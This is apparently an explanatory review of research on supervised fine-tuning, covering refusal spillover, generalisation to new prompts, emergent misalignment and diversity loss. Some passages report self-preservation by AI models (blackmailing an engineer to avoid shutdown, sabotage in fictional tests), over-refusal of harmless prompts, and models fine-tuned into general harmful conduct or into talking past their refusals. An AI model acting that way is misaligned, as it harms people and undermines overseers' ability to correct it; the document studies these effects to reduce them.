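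This is stronger evidence than a correlation that similarity plays a role, although the extra stage may have changed other things too. An automated judge slightly preferred the answers from the model without that stage. A simpler way to limit the spillover, adding the harmless prompts directly to the SFT data, raised the OR-Bench figure only to 53%.

### Whether similarity stays stable

Ren and Sutherland's formula describes a single training step, but a run has thousands. To explain how an answer's probability changes over a whole run, they assume that the relative influence of one training example on the others stays fairly stable. The kernel may grow or shrink, as long as the examples that were most similar at first remain so. Without this assumption, a rephrasing's probability might start to fall because the model no longer treats it as similar to the demonstration.

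They could check this directly only on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on a 4 strongly affected its predictions for images of 9, which look similar. The strength of these effects changed a lot over 1,000 passes through the data, but their ranking was generally stable after about the first 50.

For language models, the full kernel takes too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, calculated from the observed changes in probability. The bound was fairly stable during SFT, but this is only indirect evidence that the kernel was stable, since it could change considerably while staying above the bound.

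As a separate check, Lu and colleagues approximated the kernel itself. They measured the average similarity between harmful, seemingly harmful and ordinary prompts, using 25 of each, and found that it stayed relatively stable throughout SFT. They considered only the first token of the response, which may be enough for refusals but doesn't cover two long answers to the same prompt. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Similarity could change more when fine-tuning updates every weight.

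## Do demonstrations carry over to kinds of prompts that the dataset lacks?

Training on harmful requests made models refuse harmless requests that the dataset didn't contain. Useful behaviour can also spread to new prompts. Developers depend on this because users send far more kinds of request than any dataset includes. Researchers disagree about how far it spreads. Some argue that a few demonstrations are enough, since the base model can already answer and only needs a cue. Others argue that SFT fits the prompts in the dataset and fails when they change.

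### A thousand demonstrations

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that little coverage is needed. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

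For 300 new prompts, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL from human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations from another dataset.

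However, the researchers examined 50 of these prompts by hand and found that 43 had a training example in a related format. To test transfer, they assembled 20 prompts that had no such example and rated 9 of the answers excellent, 7 acceptable and 4 failures. That is a failure rate of 20%, compared with 12% (6 failures) for the original 50, but the samples are too small to show whether the difference is real. The people who wrote the test prompts had also been in contact with those who wrote the training prompts, which probably made the two sets more alike.

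Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### Training without prompts, or on one task

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed even more from the training data. In "response tuning", they kept LIMA's answers but replaced every prompt with an empty string, so the data didn't show which request each answer belonged to. In a second experiment, they trained on prompts and answers from a single narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles.

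An automated judge compared each model's answers to a range of general requests with those of a model fine-tuned on LIMA in the usual way. It picked the better answer to each request, so a score of 50% would mean that the two models were equally good.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School arithmetic problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
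| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning works because the base model can already match answers to requests. Given a request, the Llama base model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to a different request 80% of the time, slightly more often than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. But it assigned even higher probability to text that wasn't an answer, such as a continuation of the user's list of questions. Raising the probability of answers in general was therefore enough to make the model give the right one.

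The narrow tasks show that a model may not learn how narrow its training was. The model trained on arithmetic used the dataset's notation for requests that looked like arithmetic problems. It gave ordinary replies to most others, though it often ended them with the dataset's closing mark, four hash signs and a number. The model trained on chess was the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the answer very predictable.

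They also got a score of 24.4% from Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning, by adjusting its next-token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules raised the probability of stopping as the answer got longer, shifted the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and penalised repetition. Many of the resulting answers were coherent but not very good, so a score in the twenties shows only that a model attempts the request.

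Pretraining data may already contain instructions paired with answers, which would make these results less surprising. But OLMo's results were similar to Llama's, and its developers did not intentionally include such pairs. Hewitt and colleagues also always chose the most likely next token, which is a more important limit for the question of valid alternatives. Their scores show that the models can produce one usable answer to an unfamiliar request, but not how many other valid answers remain likely.

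### How superficial is alignment?

Later researchers generally accept that a little training can bring out a lot of existing ability, but doubt that this establishes the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that success with a few examples shows only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of what alignment normally teaches is superficial.

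*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no precise definition. Supporters of the hypothesis cite the small number of examples needed, the small number of parameters changed, or the success of prompting alone, which are different quantities. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory.

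After SFT on about 20,000 worked solutions, one 14-billion-parameter model went from solving 15% of a set of competition mathematics problems to solving 66%. The hypothesis is stated too vaguely to determine whether this was a new capability or an old one that the model had rarely used.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that SFT mostly changes stylistic tokens and that using it to force new facts into a model makes hallucinations worse. Hewitt and colleagues cite a similar finding that a base model would already have chosen about 78% of the tokens in a good answer. But they warn against reading too much into such figures, because a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change.

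### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, with the rules stated in the prompt, and then tested it with different rules.

In the first task, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each value once and equals 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the second task, the model navigates city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version. These are the scores under the unseen rules, with accuracy per step for navigation:

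| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse on every unseen rule, while RL made it better. Chu and colleagues found it necessary to start the RL runs from a model that had already learned the output format from SFT.

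The fall in text navigation from 80.8% to 1.3% makes more sense if the model kept writing "northeast" after the prompt had told it to write "slightly left" than if it simply forgot how to navigate. Random guesses among a handful of permitted commands should score higher than 1.3%.

### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation using a version of the card game and also Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban demonstrations always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts instructed the model to use the numbers 1 to 4, letters or symbols instead.

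After ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones. The researchers then built a "fake" test whose prompts asked for numbers but whose scorer accepted only the original command words. The model scored 93%, which shows that it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction about how to write the moves.

Two rules fit every demonstration in that dataset. One is to write "up" to move up, and the other is to write whatever command the prompt names for that move. Both rules have the same loss, as do the two policies in Joshi and colleagues' first theorem about likelihood fitting. The model could treat the command names as fixed because they stayed the same across all the different boards.

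To rule out the simpler rule, Lin and colleagues replaced the four command names in each demonstration with random words and defined them in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they added worked reasoning before the answers. Here are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, numbers | Sokoban, larger grid with two boxes | Cards, face cards = 10 | Cards, face cards = 5 | Cards, face cards = 11, 12, 13 |
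|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with command names but did not improve results on larger puzzles. The last column shows results for the rule change that Chu and colleagues used. Varied prompts alone left that score at 7%, and only worked reasoning raised it. In this test the model has to accept a new rule and also do arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training problems never required. Chu and colleagues' card results may therefore combine two failures, only one of which is explained by the frozen wording.

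The comparison with RL makes SFT look somewhat better than it should. The RL baseline was weak in places, with a Llama model reaching only 43% on the original Sokoban task. The researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests. The worked reasoning also came from a model they had first trained with RL on each task. They acknowledge that the study covers only two tasks and two models.

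*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that SFT memorises because of the structure of its objective, not the quality of its data. It notes that SFT still failed in Chu and colleagues' experiments when the demonstrations included errors. But changing the quality of the answers doesn't vary the rule in the prompt, so this result doesn't count against Lin and colleagues' explanation.

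### Training longer, and on more solutions

Two papers from 2026 extend the dispute from puzzles to general reasoning. Both train models on mathematics and test them on other subjects.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. (This Ren is not the author of the thesis on learning dynamics.) They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics questions with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, only a little better at code and science, and worse at following instructions. With eight passes, its performance on several of the tests outside mathematics first fell, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

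In a further comparison, every run had 640 training steps. A run that used 20,000 examples once scored 46.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and a run that used 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9%. Using all 20,000 examples eight times, with larger batches, raised the score to 63.3%. So new prompts helped, but less than repetition did, at least for long reasoning that a model needs several passes to learn.

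Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the difference in data between the two methods, since RL typically samples eight answers to each question while SFT sees one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and averaged its scores on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per question reached a lower average than RL.

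They then gave SFT as many correct answers per question as RL had found during training, about 39,000 in total, which nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match everything RL had sampled, closed the gap completely. SFT did better than RL when trained on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

To see what the extra answers contributed, Hou and colleagues had another model label the solution methods in them, which yielded 138 methods, many of them rare. In larger datasets, more of the rare methods appeared often enough to count as covered. On tests outside mathematics, models trained on the larger datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them. Answer coverage can therefore matter even to someone who wants only one good answer, because a new question may require a method that was optional on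 the training questions.

They prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer after a single training step. Each question has $K$ correct methods, and each method has its own cue in the prompt. A test prompt contains the cue for only one method, so only that method works. If the demonstrations use that method with probability at least $1/\log K$, the model's error on such prompts is at most of order $1/K^3$. If they use it with probability $1/K$ or less, the model is right at most half the time.

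Because probabilities sum to one, at most $\log K$ methods can satisfy the first condition, which is only four out of 100. RL succeeds on every method in this model, but only because its reward counts the probability of all correct answers, including ones that a real training run might never sample.

Some of the measured gap may also come from answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, while the model trained with SFT on one answer per question from the larger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that the scorer often couldn't find an answer in the form it expected.

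Together, these studies are good evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorise. They are weaker evidence that it can replace RL, because Lin and colleagues' worked reasoning and most of Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from models already trained with RL. In similar work on models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data.

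### Narrow data and broad misconduct

The Sokoban model learned a narrower rule than the researchers intended, but a model can also learn one that is too broad. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models to answer coding requests with insecure code. The models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts as well. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found it most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

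Two controls help explain the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it, so training on code wasn't the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational didn't produce it either. The answers in that control still contained security flaws, but the user wanted them.

Someone who gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user may be careless about security or willing to harm people, but giving the same code to a teacher for a security class is helpful. The prompt therefore determines which explanations of the code are plausible. A dataset without the educational framing has no examples showing that the bad conduct should be limited to code, so the model can fit it by becoming harmful in general.

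Demonstrations with nothing wrong in them can have a milder effect of this kind. Ren and colleagues trained models on long mathematical reasoning, and the models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. They often began with a warning, argued in their reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes", and then answered it. Such reasoning appeared in 67% of responses, compared with 6% for the base model. When the researchers trained on the same questions and solutions without the long reasoning, the figure was 31%, and the loss of safety was much smaller.

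One suggested explanation is that long reasoning teaches a model to persist until it finds a way past an obstacle, and that the model then treats refusal as another obstacle. The comparison supports attributing the effect to the reasoning rather than the mathematics, but this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Demonstrating good conduct

Developers want good conduct to carry over to new kinds of prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's attempts to reduce "agentic misalignment", which means harmful actions that a model takes while using tools to pursue a goal. In one fictional test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

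The team generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant could have misbehaved but didn't. SFT on these transcripts reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%.

They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. In these answers the assistant still declined to misbehave, but it tended to explain why, in the visible answer rather than in hidden reasoning. Training on the best set of these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

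An action can be consistent with several rules, and explaining the reason for it can eliminate some of them. For example, a model that declines to blackmail an engineer might be following a rule against blackmail, or it might have a habit of doing nothing when a story turns dramatic. If it also explains that coercing people to escape oversight is wrong, the second explanation becomes much less likely.

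In the most efficient dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, and none of these situations resembled the tests. Three million tokens of this "difficult advice" reduced misbehaviour to around 1%, as did about 85 million tokens of the transcripts that resembled the tests. The advice data also gave the best results on a broader automated assessment of misconduct.

These results don't isolate the effect of reasons. The extra instructions may have improved the answers in other ways. The last step in producing the advice data may have too. In that step, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without that revision, the rate was 19%. The careful wording of the answers clearly mattered, but some of the benefit could come from better judgement about what to advise. Anthropic was also testing its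 own models.

Anthropic also trained models on documents that contain no demonstrations. A mixture of texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on such documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage known as midtraining. Two models trained on different descriptions of how they should behave could have different values after identical fine-tuning. Since the demonstrations were the same, the difference in how the models generalised came from something they had learned beforehand.

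*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for behaviour missing from the fine-tuning demonstrations. The researchers wrote a charter of desired behaviour and left two of its clauses out of those demonstrations. Midtraining on documents about the charter before fine-tuning improved behaviour on the two clauses only slightly. The improvement shrank further when the researchers replaced demonstrations of these clauses in the midtraining documents with the same amount of general description. So part of the apparent transfer from principles came from examples elsewhere in the training data.

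### What the model can do and what the prompts vary

How much the same demonstrations help depends heavily on the base model. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen3 models on identical data. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model changed little or got worse on every test, including mathematics. The smaller model also kept writing very long answers, as if it had learned the length of the reasoning but not its purpose.

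The researchers also trained models on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. These solutions contain a lot of trial and error and checking, but almost no mathematical knowledge. Training on them raised Qwen3-14B's score on competition mathematics from 14.7% to 41.7%, while training on actual mathematics solutions without the long reasoning raised it only to 17.0%. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but was weaker at reasoning to begin with, went from 1.7% to 2.3% after the Countdown training. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since checking is of little use to a model that doesn't know enough to notice its errors.

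The Countdown result also shows that training on prompts that vary very little can transfer widely. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found that training on 2,000 demonstrations from Stack Exchange, with its varied questions, produced better answers than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where nearly every prompt asks how to do something. They admit that the two sites may differ in other ways.

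The conflict is smaller if carryover depends on whether the training prompts vary in the respects that will change in use. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban data had thousands of different positions, and more of them would not have taught the model to read the command names. Randomizing the names did, without adding any puzzles. Anthropic got a similar benefit in RL by adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat prompts and varying the instructions around them. The tools were no help with the requests, but training with them substantially reduced misconduct in tests where models do use tools.

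It is often hard to know in advance which features a model has treated as fixed. For Sokoban, the fake test revealed the feature because its scorer could reward the wrong rule. Kutasov and colleagues found another, the AI's name, by changing it in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a different name, which suggests that part of its safety training had taught it how Claude behaves rather than how an AI in that position should behave.

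## How much variety do models lose in fine-tuning, and how much of it was valid?

Most tests of whether fine-tuning carries over to new prompts score one answer at a time, so they don't show what happened to the other valid answers. To find out, researchers sample a model many times on each prompt, before and after fine-tuning, and compare how varied its answers are.

A model's answers usually vary less after fine-tuning. This drop in output diversity can come from making fewer mistakes, so it doesn't by itself mean that the model has lost valid alternatives. Suppose a base model answers the list-reversal prompt with one of three correct programs 70% of the time, and otherwise with one of three equally common faulty ones. We can measure its diversity as the chance that two sampled answers are different programs. The table compares this base model with two made-up fine-tuned models.

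| | Slice | `reversed` | Loop | Faulty (three kinds) | Chance that two answers differ | Same, among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Careful model | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Narrow model | 63% | 7% | 0% | 30% | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The careful model and the narrow model have lost the same amount of diversity overall, but measuring diversity among correct answers alone distinguishes them. The careful model has only stopped making mistakes. The narrow model makes as many mistakes as before, and its correct answers nearly always use the slice.

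### Measures of variety

Counting exact matches works for one-line programs but not for essays, which are almost never identical. The most detailed study of where models lose variety, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, therefore relies mainly on sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If $e_1, \dots, e_K$ are the vectors of $K$ answers to one prompt, their semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

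$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

It is 0 when all the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated on average.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. It is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix divided by $K$. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If the model gives two unrelated answers eight times each, the score is 2. If it gives one of them fifteen times and the other once, the score is about 1.3. Both measures use the same embeddings, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

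Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct word sequences and used a classifier to judge whether answers to the same prompt imply or contradict each other. For code, they compared the syntax trees of correct programs, which should distinguish a program that uses a slice from one that uses a loop more reliably than sentence embeddings do.

Whether a model appears to gain or lose diversity can depend on the measure. On a story-writing task, the measure based on word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for one of the fully trained models, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model's stories varied more in wording but were more similar in meaning. Embedding-based measures may also miss some narrowing. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* classified stories by their emotional arc and type of opening, and found that both became less varied even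 after training designed to preserve diversity.

If fine-tuning only removed mistakes, pass@k could not fall, so a fall means that correct answers have become rarer on at least some problems. A rise is less informative because pass@k ignores how varied the correct answers to a problem are.

### Three ways of training the same base model

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters in the versions they used. All of them descend from the same base model, by one of three routes:

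- The Think line goes through SFT, then DPO, then RL. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million answers with worked reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct line goes through the same three stages, but its SFT data are about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces.
- The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to RL. There are six, trained with different rewards or for different lengths of time.

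The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from arithmetic and code to summaries, stories and disputed questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts. They removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so the results cover only the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
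|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all of the diversity loss happened during SFT, which cut diversity by at least 45% on every task. In the Instruct line, the loss was spread over SFT and DPO. In both lines, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

Karouzos and colleagues' study can't separate the effects of the data, the starting point and the answer format, because all three changed together. The Instruct line's SFT started not from the base model but from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. The paper favours the explanation that answers from two teachers narrow a model more than answers from many sources, and advises developers who value variety not to rely on one or two teachers. The difference between the lines was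 also less uniform than the paper claims, since the Instruct line had lost more than the Think line after SFT on two of the 15 tasks, IFEval and WildBench.

The starting point makes it more interesting, though, that SFT on the broader data *raised* average diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. Some of the increase probably came from bad answers returning. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, diversity more than doubled, but the share of summaries that an automated judge preferred to the reference fell from 97% to 20%. However, diversity also rose among correct answers. It increased from 0.060 to 0.098 on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and it also rose on algebra, geometry and short programs.

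The 93% for RL-Zero doesn't make a strong case for skipping SFT, because these models had also improved much less, and a model that has changed little will keep most of its diversity. On GSM8K they got between 50% and 61% of single answers right, against 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

The exception was an RL-Zero model with extra training on code, which solved 66% of the programming problems in HumanEval on a single try. Its answers had a semantic diversity of 0.439, nearly five times the finished Instruct model's 0.093. Among correct answers alone, it was less varied than the Instruct model, at 0.071 against 0.091, so nearly all of its extra diversity came from programs that failed. RL can also narrow a model's answers to questions on which it has not yet earned any reward, as *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) reports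 for mathematics questions that its models had not yet solved.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

For the six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both over all 16 answers and over only the correct ones. If fine-tuning lowers the first figure but not the second, it has only removed errors. If both fall by the same amount, the model's correct answers have become less varied.

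They report that 83.4% of the drop on IFEval remained among correct answers. The figure was 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, between 57% and 64% on the three mathematics tasks, and under 10% on HumanEval. We can also calculate these shares from the averages in the paper, which give higher values for most tasks. Here are the averages for the base model and the Think model after SFT:

| Task | All answers, base → SFT | Correct answers, base → SFT | Share of the drop that remains | Share reported in the text |
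|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.191 | 0.333 → 0.180 | 97% | 83.4% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.054 | 0.119 → 0.051 | 74% | 57–64% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.107 | 0.145 → 0.080 | 71% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.061 | 0.135 → 0.060 | 68% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.081 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 66% | 38% |

Across all the Think and Instruct checkpoints, the same calculation gives 91 to 97% for IFEval and 54 to 66% for MBPP. The paper may have averaged differently, for instance prompt by prompt. On either set of figures, a large part of the variety lost on IFEval and mathematics was among correct answers. For MBPP, that part was more than half by the calculation here, but not by the paper's figures.

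The high share on IFEval is weaker evidence than it looks. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys a formal constraint in the prompt, which a rambling or unhelpful answer can do, so some of the "correct" answers that disappeared may have been bad. Tests on a program are stricter, which may partly explain why the code tasks show a smaller share.

The HumanEval figure has the opposite weakness. By one of the paper's counts, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems within 16 attempts. Diversity among correct answers can be measured only on problems with at least two correct answers, so the base model's figure comes from two dozen problems at most, presumably easy ones with an obvious solution. The base model might have shown more variety on the others if it had been able to solve them.

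The most direct evidence about methods comes from comparing programs' syntax trees. On MBPP, the average distance between the trees of two correct programs for the same exercise, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.53 after SFT in the Think line and 0.68 in the Instruct line. The fine-tuned models still solved exercises in more than one way, but their solutions shared much more structure. The changes on HumanEval were small.

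This narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful, for example when a majority vote picks the most common final answer. When the Think model answered algebra problems without its reasoning, it got about 49% right on a single try, the same as one of the RL-Zero models. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. This comparison is more informative than the one on GSM8K, where the finished Think model gained only 0.4 points from voting but was already right 93% of the time.

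Narrowing didn't usually reduce the number of problems that the models could solve at least once. From the base model to SFT, pass@16 rose in both lines on algebra, geometry and IFEval, barely changed on MBPP, and fell only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On algebra after SFT, the Think model got more single answers right than the Instruct model (76% against 56%), but it solved fewer of the problems over 16 tries (79% against 83%).

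### Disputed questions and stories

No program can check an answer to a disputed question, so we can't separate removed errors from lost valid alternatives where the distinction matters most. The total loss of diversity on these questions was among the largest. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, SFT removed 75% of semantic diversity in the Think line and 65% in the Instruct line. By the end of training, both had lost 78%.

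A drop in embedding diversity doesn't show which opinions disappeared. Suppose we ask a model sixteen times whether a town should close its centre to cars. Diversity would be low if all sixteen answers argued for closing it, but also if all sixteen gave a balanced account of both sides. Embeddings can't distinguish these two cases, yet someone who reads one balanced account learns about more positions than someone who reads a single one-sided answer from a varied model. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but not which perspectives a model has lost.

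Their measure of contradiction comes a little closer. On PRISM it was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for the finished Think model and 0.95 for the finished Instruct model, where values above 1 mean that answers to the same prompt contradict each other more than they agree. The Think model may therefore still take different sides while phrasing its answers more alike, or it may just be inconsistent, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

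Stories show the trade-off between quality and variety most clearly. The base model's outputs were more varied on stories than on any other task here, with an effective 6.9 distinct stories out of 16, compared with 2.6 for the finished models in both lines. An automated judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a person who wants one story is much better off with a fine-tuned model. The lost variety matters to someone who wants sixteen different stories, although many of the base model's may not have been worth keeping.

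### Turning the reasoning off

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format might itself make them give the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer directly.

When the model answered without reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry and HumanEval. Diversity barely changed on GSM8K (0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without), and it didn't recover on the other mathematics and code tasks either. The researchers conclude that training built the narrowing into the model's weights, and that users can't undo it by asking for direct answers.

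For these tasks the conclusion is reasonable. The paper also states that turning off the reasoning never restored diversity, but by its own figures diversity roughly doubled on the three summarisation tasks. The judge rated these summaries much lower, so the added variety may have been mostly worse summaries, but without a way to check them we can't rule out that some valid alternatives came back. The models also hadn't been trained to answer from an empty reasoning section, and the test didn't measure whether the reasoning itself was varied.

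Users can also change the sampling temperature. The researchers used 0.6 for every model, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At its recommended settings, the base model's average diversity was 0.368 instead of 0.323, so the lower temperature didn't create the gap between the base and fine-tuned models and if anything made it look smaller. The researchers made this comparison only for the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety a higher temperature would restore in the fine-tuned ones.

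### When further training lowers pass@k

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, changed during fine-tuning. They trained the models for ten passes over 30,000 mathematics examples and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Single-try accuracy kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined.

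The paper describes the decline as rapid but shows it mostly in graphs. In the numbers it gives, pass@8 on GSM8K falls by a fairly small amount, from 76.0% at the best checkpoint to 73.7% at the last. The fall may be larger at higher values of $k$. The paper attributes the pass@8 numbers to Qwen in one place and the matching ones for smaller $k$ to Gemma in another.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions because pass@k depends on how success is distributed across problems. If $a$ is the average single-try accuracy over all problems and $v$ is its variance from problem to problem, then for $k \ge 2$

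$$\text{average pass@}k \;\le\; 1 - \left((1-a)^2 + v\right)^{k/2}$$

with equality at $k = 2$. Suppose further training raises $a$ from 0.50 to 0.55 but also raises $v$ from 0.05 to 0.15, because the model now solves some problems almost always and others almost never. Pass@1 goes up by five points, while pass@2 falls from 70% to about 65%.

Dang and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma. The average error on GSM8K fell during SFT, but the problems increasingly separated into ones the model nearly always solved and ones it nearly always got wrong. Its solutions also became more alike in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and embeddings. These three measures include wrong solutions, so on their own they could reflect the removal of errors. But pass@k fell because correct solutions to some problems had become rarer, which the removal of errors can't explain.

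They attribute the effect to overconfidence. A model with many parameters can fit its training examples perfectly, after which it can lower the loss further only by becoming more certain. It also becomes more certain on new problems, including those where its most probable answer is wrong. They reproduced the effect with a linear classifier, whose pass@k fell during training while its accuracy still improved.

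Many of the correct answers missing from the last checkpoint's samples were still among its most probable answers. Dang and colleagues found that a list of its eight most probable different final answers would contain the correct one for 87.8% of problems, compared with 73.7% for eight ordinary samples. Obtaining such a list takes a lot of compute, because they estimated it from many samples. Raising the temperature increased variety but lowered accuracy. Averaging the weights of an early checkpoint and a late one worked better, raising both pass@1 and pass@k above the late checkpoint's. So a model can reach the accuracy of longer training without losing this much variety.

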